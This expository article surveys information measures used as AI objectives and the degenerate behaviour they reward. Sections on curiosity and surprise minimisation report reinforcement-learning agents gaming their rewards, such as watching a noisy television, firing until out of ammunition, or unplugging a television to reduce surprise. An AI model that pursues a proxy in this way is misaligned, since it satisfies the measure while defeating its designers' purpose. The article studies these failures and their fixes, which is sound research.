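# Information measures as objectives for AI, and the wrong outcomes they reward

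## What information measures are and what happens when they are optimised

Information theory is the mathematical study of how much one thing reveals about another. It began with telegraphs and telephones. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) worked out how much information a line can carry and how to measure what a source of messages produces. Entropy, mutual information and the theory's other quantities are called information measures, and they are computed from probabilities alone, without reference to what the outcomes mean. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since used them as objectives for a machine to maximise or minimise. For example, a robot may earn reward for meeting something it failed to predict, or for reaching a place where its actions make a large difference. Nobody has to tell such a machine which outcomes are good, but for the same reason,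 the behaviour with the highest score can be one that nobody wanted.

### Why designers want an objective without labels

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state (a description of its situation), takes an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

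Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, call a reward extrinsic when an expert supplies it for a particular task, and they describe problems with such rewards. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross rooms and collect objects such as keys before its score changes. An agent that starts out acting at random almost never gets that far, so it has nothing to learn from. A designer can add smaller rewards along the way, but this takes expert knowledge, often introduces errors, and may require already knowing the solution. For example, a designer who wants to reward a robot for each step along the shortest route to its goal must first find that route. People can instead label the agent's behaviour as good or bad, which avoids the need for a formula but takes their time.

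An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own experience or its own model of the world. Aubret and colleagues adopt Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, which calls an activity intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, "independently of their semantics". Information measures fit that definition. In *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, Chen and Prokopenko (2024) say these measures have the advantage of being "universal and domain-invariant". They apply several of them to a standard physical model of a magnet, which has no task in the ordinary sense.

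An objective with no term for a task can also prepare an agent for that task rather well, at least in simulation. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic objectives in one common learning system. It sorts them into curiosity (reward for prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress), entropy (reward for visiting rarely seen states) and competency (reward for being able to produce outcomes that an observer can tell apart). The agents explored without guidance from the task's reward and built a predictive model of their surroundings. The researchers then trained task behaviour inside that model and compared the result with an agent that had pursued the task from the start. On 25 simulated body-control tasks, many of the objectives matched the task-trained agent. On Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting that the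 agents saw only as images, the best objective reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score.

### The measures

Surprisal is the simplest information measure. If a model gave probability $q(x)$ to an outcome $x$ that then happened, the surprisal is $-\log_2 q(x)$, so it depends on the model's forecast as well as on what happened. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at one in eight and it rains, her surprisal is 3 bits. If she had said one half, it would have been 1 bit, and if she had been certain of rain, zero.

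Entropy is the average surprisal of a random variable under its true distribution $p$:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $Y$:

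$$H(X \mid Y) = \sum_y p(y)\,H(X \mid Y=y).$$

The suit of a card drawn from a well-shuffled pack has an entropy of 2 bits, because the four suits are equally likely. If a player learns that the card is red, only hearts and diamonds remain, and the entropy falls to 1 bit.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the price of a wrong model. It is the average extra surprisal that someone pays for using the distribution $q$ when $p$ is true:

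$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

A gambler who believes that the nine-in-ten coin is fair gets 1 bit of surprisal from every toss, while a gambler with the right odds averages 0.469 bits. The difference, 0.531 bits, is the divergence. Average surprisal is always the sum of entropy and divergence, $H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$. When it is used as an objective, a forecaster who just watches can lower it only by correcting the believed probabilities $q$, but an agent that acts can also change the true probabilities $p$, making the world more or less random.

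Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells, on average, about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

The colour of the card gives 1 bit about its suit, because it reduces the uncertainty about suit from 2 bits to 1. The suit also gives 1 bit about the colour, because it reduces the uncertainty about colour from 1 bit to 0. The measure is symmetric in this way for every pair of variables, and it is zero when the two are independent.

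Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input distribution can reach:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Shannon's simple example is a teletype with 32 symbols of equal duration, each of which arrives intact and carries 5 bits. On a remote control with four buttons, two of which select the same television channel, pressing all four equally often transmits 1.5 bits per press from button to screen. Pressing them so that the three channels come up equally often transmits $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, which is the most possible and is called the capacity. Capacity measures what a person could do with the buttons, regardless of what she actually does. When the inputs are an agent's actions and the outputs are the later states of its surroundings, researchers call the capacity empowerment.

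### Uncertainty that learning removes, and uncertainty that it leaves

Entropy combines two kinds of uncertainty that a learner would want to separate. One comes from not knowing a fact that observation could reveal, and the other comes from randomness that no amount of learning removes.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a simple imaginary machine that separates them. The machine has a display that shows digits and colours, and an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. The agent's first action permanently commits it to one of two modes, inspection or play. If it picks inspection, it immediately learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display is dark from then on. If it picks play, the display stays on and responds to button presses by a probabilistic rule that the agent already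 knows, but the agent isn't told whether the alarm will ring.

Suppose, as they do, that the agent begins with even odds on whether the alarm will ever ring. The first observation is then one of four equally likely combinations of digit and colour, whichever mode the agent picks, and its entropy is 2 bits. Under inspection, however, the digit carries the answer about the alarm and only the colour is a coin toss, while under play both are coin tosses. Write $O$ for the observation and $W$ for the unknown facts about the machine. The entropy splits:

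$$H(O) = H(O \mid W) + I(O;W).$$

The first term is irreducible randomness, and the second is what the agent can expect to learn. The terms are 1 + 1 bits for inspection and 2 + 0 for play, so a reward for surprisal averages 2 bits in both cases. A reward for information gain includes only the second term. Information gain is the change in the learner's beliefs, measured in bits. Viteri and colleagues write it as the KL divergence $\sum_w p(w)\log_2 \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$, where $q$ is the beliefs before an observation and $p$ the beliefs after it.

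The example cleanly separates uncertainty that more experience can reduce from uncertainty that it can't, because it comes with a complete list of the ways the machine might behave. A different list could divide the uncertainty differently. For instance, the order of a shuffled pack of cards is random to the players, but not to someone who filmed the shuffle and can replay it in slow motion. An agent that uses a neural network instead of an explicit list has to estimate which of its errors more experience would correct, and its estimates may be wrong.

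### Proxies, and the world an objective puts first

Shannon wrote on the first page of his paper that messages often refer to things in the world, but that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". Ignoring content is useful for that problem because the designer of a telephone line does not know which messages people will send, so the line has to work for any message they might choose.

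An information measure becomes an objective when somebody uses it to decide what is worth doing, and engineers did so early. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) describes designers of radar and similar systems who chose the detectors that maximised the transmission rate, although Shannon's theorem gives that rate its significance only where someone encodes messages for the channel. The paper says that this procedure is "unjustified" without further analysis, and that the problem of attaching a measure of value to such systems remains.

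Washburn's *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, an essay on military operations research, illustrates the objection with a numerical example. A commander is deciding whether to fire at a tank. It is probably an enemy (probability 0.9) but may be a friend (0.1), and its serial number is as likely to be odd as even. Whether the tank is friend or foe has an entropy of 0.469 bits, while whether the serial number is odd or even has an entropy of 1 bit. A commander who wanted the most informative measurement would therefore check the serial number. Washburn grants that the calculation can be confined to relevant facts, but adds that the line between relevant and irrelevant will not always be obvious. Drawing that line also requires the human judgement that an information measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

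AI researchers have general terms for describing such problems. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the thing they want. Reward misspecification is the error of writing a reward on which an agent can score highly without doing what the designer intended. Specification gaming is the resulting behaviour, in which an agent satisfies its objective as written without achieving the objective's purpose. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure which used to track something well tends to stop tracking it once people optimise the measure.

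An objective scores every world an agent could bring about, and so ranks them. An agent that optimises weakly ends up somewhere in the better half of the ranking, where a rough proxy for the intended purpose may work quite well. An agent that optimises hard ends up near the top, so how the proxy ranks middling worlds no longer matters. An information measure should therefore be judged by which world it ranks first. If the behaviour that scores highest fails the purpose for which someone chose the proxy, that behaviour is a degenerate maximum.

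### Four lamps

A person presses one of two buttons, marked red and green, at random with equal probability. A lamp then shows red or green. The button pressed is $A$ and the colour shown is $S$. A hidden fair coin may determine the lamp's colour, regardless of the button. The lamp may instead be stuck on one colour, always match the button, or always show the other colour.

| Lamp | $H(S)$ | $H(S \mid A)$ | $I(A;S)$ | How often the colour matches the button |
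|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | half the time |
| Stuck | 0 | 0 | 0 | half the time |
| Obedient | 1 | 0 | 1 | always |
| Reversed | 1 | 0 | 1 | never |

The coin lamp shows each colour half the time, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its colour. Knowing which button the person pressed does not reduce that uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero. It is also zero for the stuck lamp, whose colour is never uncertain. The obedient lamp shows each colour half the time because the person presses at random, but anyone who sees which button was pressed knows the colour, so the mutual information is the full 1 bit. The same calculation gives 1 bit for the reversed lamp.

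A machine that chooses the wiring to maximise surprise given the action, $H(S \mid A)$, installs the coin, a lamp that the buttons do not influence. If it minimises entropy, $H(S)$, it installs the stuck lamp. If it maximises mutual information, the obedient lamp and the reversed one tie for first. Channel capacity does not break the tie, since it is 1 bit for each. No formula that combines the three information columns can break it either, because the two lamps have the same values in all three. They differ only in the last column, which is the only one that uses the words on the buttons. The reversed lamp is the worst of the four in that column, even though it ties for first on mutual information.

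This is because mutual information depends on the probability of each pair of button and colour, not on the colours' names. Swapping "red" and "green" in a description of the reversed lamp's output gives a description of the obedient lamp. A relabelling is a change of this kind, which pairs different outcomes with the goals or actions but otherwise leaves all the probabilities the same.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves the general result for a person who pursues one of several goals through an interface. It compares the mutual information between the goal and the course of events with attainment, meaning whether the person reaches the goal. In the smallest case, there are two equally likely goals, and a working interface delivers the chosen one nine times in ten and otherwise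 fails in a way that looks the same for both. An observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the goal and loses all of it in nine cases out of ten and none of it in the tenth, so the mutual information is 0.9 bits. If the interface is rewired so that each goal yields the other's outcome, the mutual information is still 0.9 bits, but attainment falls from 90% to zero. Therefore, no statistic that stays the same under relabelling can guarantee any level of attainment, however high the statistic is.

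A person with a reversed lamp can notice the reversal and press the other button from then on, which is a fair point in favour of mutual information. A high value means that some way of using the buttons would work, which is not true of the coin or the stuck lamp. The proof holds the person's behaviour fixed, but in practice the harm from the reversal depends on whether she can see the result and try again. She wastes only one press if it is a lamp, but if the buttons control a car she may not get a second attempt. If somebody redraws the wiring at random before every press, she can never learn it. To her, the lamp then behaves like the coin and $I(A;S)$ is zero, although an assistant that knows the current wiring will compute 1 bit each time.

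Wirings like these are hand-picked, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. They ranked the states in each environment twice, once by mutual information between goal and outcome and once by a score that rises with attainment. The average rank correlation was 0.619, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The same state came first in both rankings in 41.8% of environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare agreement at about this level to a coin flip, which seems a little harsh, because picking at random among 50 states would agree 2% of the time. The state with the best attainment score was also, on average, at the 96.4th percentile for mutual information. But every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, and no interface was scrambled. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that scrambled interfaces, like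 the lamp wired backwards, can reduce the agreement between mutual information and attainment to zero. Outcomes that matter to no goal, like the tank's serial number, can do the same to the agreement between channel capacity and the mutual information between goal and outcome.

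## Rewarding surprise: the noisy television

In reinforcement learning, curiosity usually means a reward for prediction error. The agent has a model that forecasts its next observation from its current observation and its action, and the worse the forecast turns out to be, the more the agent earns. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as the surprisal

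$$r_t = -\log q(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $q$ is the model's forecast. In practice they use the squared distance between forecast and outcome, which equals the surprisal up to constants if the model forecasts a bell curve of fixed width. The model keeps training on what the agent sees. A place that the agent has visited many times should therefore become predictable and stop paying, so the agent has to go somewhere new to earn more.

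This works well in video games. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments with curiosity as the only reward. The agents never received the game's score during training, yet one version outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the 48 Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent discovered 11 levels. Agents also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which their models could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next, so an agent that seeks novelty often scores points too.

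### What still pays when learning is finished

Take one situation and one action. Let $p$ be the true distribution of the next observation and $q$ the model's forecast. For any outcome $o$,

$$-\log_2 q(o) = -\log_2 p(o) + \log_2 \frac{p(o)}{q(o)}.$$

Averaging both sides over the outcomes that really occur gives the expected reward, which is the familiar sum of entropy and divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim p}\left[-\log_2 q(o)\right] = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q).$$

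Training the model can reduce the divergence to zero, but it doesn't change the entropy. An agent with a perfect model therefore gets an expected reward equal to the entropy of the outcome of its next action, and this reward is highest where the world is most random.

Suppose a television shows one of 16 equally likely channels at each step. Once the model has learned the odds, every step spent watching yields $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, however long the agent watches. The same building has 100 rooms that the agent has never entered. The model assigns probability 1/16 to each room's actual appearance, so the first visit also yields 4 bits. After that visit the model assigns the room's appearance probability 1, so later visits yield nothing. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that only visits rooms collects at most 400 bits, while an agent that only watches television collects 4,000.

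If an agent needs one extra step through a familiar corridor to reach each room, it earns less by visiting the rooms and then watching television than by only watching television. The tour takes 200 steps and earns 400 bits, and the remaining 800 steps earn 3,200, for a total of 3,600. Watching television throughout earns 4,000. If the agent had a coin to toss instead of a television, it would earn 1 bit a step from tossing and 2 from touring, so its best plan would be to see every room and then toss the coin until time ran out.

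This can happen even when the world is not random. Burda and colleagues point out that outcomes can also be unpredictable to the agent because its learning algorithm is poor, its model is too simple or it sees only part of its surroundings.

### Predicting only what the agent can affect

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces both the method and the problem to two 1991 papers by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. One used prediction errors directly as rewards. The other dealt with how randomness can trap such an agent, and proposed rewarding errors that shrink over time. Schmidhuber later gave the example of an agent watching white noise on a television screen.

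Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, took another approach, because they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure whether errors were shrinking. Their example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will be, so it stays curious about the leaves, although they don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues sort the things that change an agent's view into things it controls, things it doesn't control but that affect it (such as another driver's car), and things it neither controls nor is affected by, such as the leaves, which curiosity should ignore.

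The method predicts features, a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, instead of the image itself. One network takes the features of two successive images and predicts which action the agent took between them. This training pushes the features to include whatever helps identify the action, but not details such as leaves. A second network takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, and its squared error is the curiosity reward. A weakness is that the features may omit the other driver's car, because the agent does not control that car and including it does little to help predict the agent's action.

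Pathak and colleagues tested the method in VizDoom, a 3D game, on a map with nine rooms and one reward, for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, an ordinary learning agent never found it, while the curious agent learned to find it every time. From 350 steps, the curious agent reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, and an agent that was curious about raw pixels never succeeded. The researchers then covered 40% of the image with white noise and repeated the 270-step task. The agent with learned features still scored perfectly, but the pixel-based agent, which had managed the task without noise, struggled.

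### The remote control

The agent's actions had no effect on the white noise in that test. Burda and colleagues also built a maze in which the agent could trigger the noise itself. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal and earned the task's reward only by reaching the goal. Without curiosity, the agent never found the goal in any trial, but with it, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time. When they added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, both for features of the kind Pathak and colleagues had used and for features from a network with random weights.

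Learned features fail here because the first network is trained to predict the agent's action from the images before and after it. The channel changes only when the agent uses the remote control, so the features have to include enough of the picture on the screen to tell one channel from another. The second network then has to predict those features. Its input includes the button press but not which of the 16 channels comes next, so its error never goes away. The method removes things the agent can't influence, but the agent can change the channel even though it can't predict the result.

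Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, describe the agent in the maze as switching channels forever. Burda and colleagues themselves report a milder result, in which agents given enough training sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. But those agents also earned the task's reward, which gave them a reason to leave the television that an agent with curiosity alone would not have had.

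Savinov and colleagues found similar behaviour without adding a television. They trained agents in randomly generated 3D mazes where the standard actions include firing a gun. An agent using the method of Pathak and colleagues learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the picture in a way its model predicted badly. When the researchers removed the fire action, the agent tended to get stuck near walls, they suspect because a small movement close to a patterned wall changes the view a great deal.

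Their own method rewards an agent for observations that take effort to reach. The agent stores observations in a memory, which it empties at the end of each episode. A network estimates whether the current observation is more than a few steps from everything in the memory, and the agent gets a bonus only if it is. A new channel is one step away from the old one, so changing the channel should earn no bonus. To test this, they filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a screen that changed only when the agent used a special action. The screen then showed either one of 30 animal pictures or a new pattern of noise.

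| Agent | No screen | 30 pictures | Noise | Area covered with no task reward or screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curiosity | 8.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 191 |
| Prediction error, learned features | 11.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 72 |
| Reachability, network trained beforehand | 24.7 | 7.4 | 11.3 | 475 |
| Reachability, network trained alongside the agent | 40.5 | 16.8 | 12.5 | 472 |
| Bonus for map squares visited | 54.3 | 36.3 | 35.4 | 796 |

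The first three numeric columns give the average task reward per episode, with 10 points for each visit to the goal. With no task reward, the agent given a curiosity bonus for prediction errors covered less than half as much ground as the agent with no bonus. Reachability did much better, but the screen hurt its performance too. With 30 pictures, the version trained beforehand lost 70% of its reward and finished barely ahead of the agent with no bonus. Distraction can't explain all of the loss. The agent in the last row earned its bonus from its true position on the map, which no picture can affect, and it still lost about a third of its reward, perhaps because the screen hid part of the maze.

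### Separating noise from what the agent has yet to learn

Another fix is to have the agent predict something that contains no randomness. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) use a network with fixed random weights to turn each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce the list, and its error is the bonus. The first network always gives the same list for the same picture, so the second can learn the list even if nobody can predict when the picture will appear. A television with 16 channels stops producing a bonus once the agent has seen each channel often enough.

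On *Montezuma's Revenge*, random network distillation averaged 8,152 points. An agent with no bonus averaged 2,497, one with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation averaged 400, and the human average is 4,753. The agent that predicted next observations ended up going back and forth between two rooms. In this version of the game, the simulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. The doorway therefore had the same effect as a noisy television, because an agent near it can't predict whether its next step will take it through.

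Random network distillation rewards agents for seeing rare things, some of which are dangerous. After collecting the points they could reliably get, agents trained with it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. The researchers suggest that such moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. A television that always shows something new is also a problem. A black-and-white screen of only 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible pictures, so an agent watching random static on it would practically never see the same picture twice. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents playing *Mario* and *Space Invaders* an extra action that replaced the next frame with photographs. This trapped agents that used random network distillation and agents that used the learned features of Pathak and colleagues.

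Disagreement among several models can be a better sign of what remains to be learned. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), by Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, rewards an agent where the forecasts of an ensemble differ. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) explains that the models start with different weights and see the data in different orders, so their forecasts differ on anything new and converge once they have trained on it. For a random television, the models should all come to predict the same average picture, so the disagreement disappears even though the forecast is still wrong at every step.

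When an agent is rewarded for disagreement among its models, the reward from noise takes time to fade. Suppose that each model estimates the brightness of a flickering pixel by averaging $n$ of its own observations. If the flicker has variance $\sigma^2$, the averages differ with variance $\sigma^2/n$. Over 1,000 steps, the reward adds up to $\sigma^2(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{1000})$, or about $7.5\sigma^2$, compared with $1{,}000\sigma^2$ for squared prediction error. In a small simulation with a stable region and a noisy one, Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that disagreement fell over time in both. In environments with little randomness, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta report results as good as or slightly better than those of other methods in most cases, so rewarding disagreement does not seem to hurt performance much there. But models that share a blind spot can still agree on a wrong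 forecast, and the agent then earns nothing for investigating it.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a single network with two outputs. One output predicts each pixel $o_j$ of the next image, and the other estimates how large the error will be because of noise alone, $\hat\sigma_j^2$. The reward subtracts this estimate from the squared error, averaged over $D$ pixels:

$$r = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left[(o_j - \hat o_j)^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma_j^2\right].$$

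If the model is perfect and $\eta$ is 1, the average reward from noise is zero. In small grid worlds with four or six rooms, a television greatly reduced the number of states that an ordinary curious agent visited but hardly affected this agent. It also resisted the television in *Mario* and *Space Invaders*. For those two games, $\eta$ was 2, so a perfectly estimated noise source would give the agent an average reward of $-\sigma^2$ per pixel at each step. That reward gives the agent a reason to avoid noisy places, including a corridor that leads to new rooms.

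They also found a natural trap in *Bank Heist*, an Atari game in which a getaway car drives around a maze looking for banks. Leaving the maze and coming back puts the banks in new random places. An agent with learned features kept going in and out while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared right on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. Subtracting the noise made the agent cover more of the maze and score fewer points, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration in this game.

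The subtraction is only as accurate as the noise estimate. Mavor-Parker and colleagues note that such estimates can be unreliable for observations unlike those in training, which are the ones a curious agent looks for. If the network overestimates the noise in a new room, the agent receives too little reward for exploring it.

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, separate noise from novelty after the event. The agent summarizes whatever it could not have foreseen about the outcome, then gives this summary to its model before scoring the model's forecast. For the television, the summary would be the channel number. Once the model has learned what each channel looks like, its forecast is right and earns no reward. The summary has to exclude anything that the model could have worked out from the observation and the action. If it contained the whole outcome, the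 model could copy it, and new rooms would earn no reward either. Jarrett and colleagues built the idea into an existing curiosity method, BYOL-Explore, and their tests include persistent noise and randomly repeated actions.

Researchers have also revived Schmidhuber's proposal to reward shrinking errors. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as still an open problem and proposes an agent that monitors its own learning progress, as experiments suggest people do. The model's loss on the television is 4 bits both before and after an update, so there is no progress to reward. The difficulty has been measuring progress without heavy computation, and the paper on random network distillation describes earlier methods of this kind as computationally demanding and hard to scale.

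### Surprise as a bonus for language models

Researchers have also added such bonuses to the training of language models. Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers more alike, and a bonus for surprise is meant to keep them varied. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of one) as the action, and rewards prediction error as Pathak and colleagues did.

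*CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, rewards a model for answers to which the model itself assigns low probability. The bonus uses perplexity, which rises with the average surprisal per token. The same model produces and forecasts the text, so in the decomposition above $p$ and $q$ are the same and the divergence is zero from the start. Apart from adjustments for length, the average surprisal is the entropy of the model's own output, and the model can raise it by writing more randomly. Some randomness is useful, because a model that tries several approaches is more likely to find one that works. But the paper warns that an unconstrained bonus could reward surprising answers that are poor or wrong, so it limits the bonus to a fixed fraction of the size of the ordinary reward. If wrong answers earn zero, this limit removes the bonus for surprising nonsense. It also removes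 the bonus for failed new approaches to problems the model has never solved, even though rare rewards were a main reason for using curiosity. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes the method's second signal as the variance among several critics, which are networks that estimate how much reward to expect. This is a form of ensemble disagreement.

Single tokens can also dominate a surprise bonus. A token with a probability of one in a million carries about 20 bits of surprisal, as much as 20 coin tosses. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), which rewards unlikely steps in a chain of reasoning, adds a penalty to keep a few such tokens from dominating. *Count Counts* (2025) gives larger bonuses to less familiar states, then filters out isolated spikes. On mathematics problems where the model has no tools, it also excludes any Python code the model writes,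 treating it as irrelevant and noisy. This filtering depends on a person's judgement of what matters for the task.

The form of a bonus determines whether it changes what the model ends up doing. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) rewards a chatbot for learning about the person it is talking to, and compares this with reward shaping. In reward shaping, each state has a fixed value called its potential, and the bonus for a step is the change in potential. Such a bonus provably leaves the best policy unchanged. If we ignore the discounting of later rewards, the gains and losses cancel whenever the agent returns to where it started. Surprisal bonuses don't cancel, because an agent can switch channels, return to the first one and still have earned 4 bits for every press. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly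 warns that persistent bonuses can keep an agent exploring what it already understands and bias its final policy. One remedy is to shrink the bonus during training so that the television's rewards eventually stop mattering, but the designer then has to guess how long exploration should take.

*Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* describes an agent that operates phone apps. When the agent is uncertain in an app it has not seen before, it looks up outside information and writes itself a reference card. It gets no reward for being surprised or uncertain, so it has no incentive to seek out more uncertainty.

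## Rewarding predictability: the dark room and agents that remove randomness

If the sign of the curiosity reward is reversed, the agent earns more the better its model predicted what it observes:

$$r_t = \log_2 q(o_t).$$

This reward averages $-(H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q))$. For outcomes that can be counted, surprisal is never negative, so the highest possible average is zero. The agent reaches it when one outcome always happens and its model has learned to give that outcome probability 1. A constant input has no entropy and a model learns it quickly, so an agent sitting in a dark, silent room soon earns the maximum. Watching the 16-channel television now earns an average of $-4$ bits a step.

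The agent can escape the television's randomness by going to the dark room or by unplugging the television. Suppose it sees the screen until it does one or the other, and each step adds 4 bits of surprise. If the plug is three steps away and the dark room five, the agent receives 12 bits by unplugging and 20 by leaving, so it pulls the plug. If the dark room is only two steps away, leaving adds just 8 bits, so the agent goes there and the television stays on. The same objective can therefore produce hiding or interference, depending on which exposes the agent to less surprise.

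### Why animals don't sit in the dark

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, the best-known theory of this kind, holds that organisms perceive and act to minimise free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than surprisal and is easier for them to estimate. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the obvious objection that animals minimising surprisal should find a dark corner and stay there, yet they play and explore. The paper is written as a conversation between a theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark).

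Thornton argues that surprise depends on an interpretation. Someone who turns up for a football match and sees the players running around the edge of the pitch may decide that it is an athletics meeting. The scene is then no longer surprising, but only because the spectator has changed the probabilities. If organisms may have any interpretation at all, the theory is true by definition and predicts nothing. If the probabilities are just the frequencies of raw sensory data, the theory wrongly predicts that animals will go to the nearest dark room and never move again.

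Friston replies by distinguishing two quantities, $H(s)$ and $H(s \mid m)$, where $s$ is what the organism senses and $m$ is the model it embodies. Despite the notation, the second is the average surprisal under the model's forecasts. Suppose an animal's model treats 16 street scenes as equally likely and gives darkness a probability of 1 in 1,024. Each look has a surprisal of about 4 bits in the street and 10 bits in the dark, even though nothing in the dark ever changes, so the animal leaves the dark. Cave-dwelling species have the opposite model and stay. Friston accepts that this is circular ("Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist") and compares it to the circularity in natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit.

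This keeps an animal out of the dark for good only if time spent there can't overwrite the expectation. An animal that kept updating its forecasts would eventually expect darkness, and its surprisal would fall to zero. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that expectations can be innate, such as an aversion to dehydration, or shaped by learning. An expectation of being hydrated that experience can't change works as a goal, because the animal acts to make it true. Accepting this reply therefore means conceding that the goal is stored in the model, where evolution put it, and that minimising surprise is only the means of pursuing it. In the dialogue that Friston and colleagues wrote, Thornton ends with the similar complaint that the principle needs such contingent influences to be in full working order but does not explain how they operate.

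In 2020 the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the dark-room objection to predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by minimising prediction error. If a theorist can add an expectation to fit whatever people do, the theory is too flexible to test. Defenders sometimes come close to conceding this. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers the objection by noting that models differ between species and individuals, so what each one minimises has to be assessed case by case. Sun and Firestone also considered the answer that exploring now reduces errors later, but pointed out that people ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which may not reduce errors even in the long run.

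One reply, by Van de Cruys and colleagues, is that organisms optimistically predict they will find something good outside, and act on that prediction. This explicitly builds the goal into the predictions. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an animal built for dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" when it settled in one, so optimism can't be what makes other animals leave.

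Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, replied that an organism has to minimise free energy over a long future, and so should choose the plan with the lowest expected free energy. In one common form this is

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \tilde p(o)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{information gain}\right],$$

where $\tilde p$ is the organism's built-in expectations about what it will observe. The second term gives it a reason to leave a dark room as long as there is something to learn outside. Once it has nothing left to learn, that term is zero and the built-in expectations decide again. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* credits expected free energy with solving the problem, but the reason it gives is that humans do not expect to spend long periods in the dark, although a bat might. That is Friston's answer of 2012. Seth and colleagues grant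 that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, and they describe the free-energy principle as a framework that generates testable hypotheses and is not itself one.

The circularity matters less in biology, where researchers can investigate which expectations an animal has. A robot has no evolutionary history to supply expectations, so its designer must either write them in, which amounts to giving it a goal, or let it learn them and risk that it will stay in a dark room if it finds one.

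### An agent that tries to keep its world familiar

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, mostly took the second course. SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. The agent begins each episode (one run of a game or simulation) with no record of what is normal. After every action it receives

$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the new state and $p_{\theta_{t-1}}$ is a probability distribution fitted to the states it has already seen in that episode. It then adds the new state to its record and fits the distribution again. The policy takes the fitted distribution and the step number as inputs along with the state, because the same state can be strange early in an episode and familiar later.

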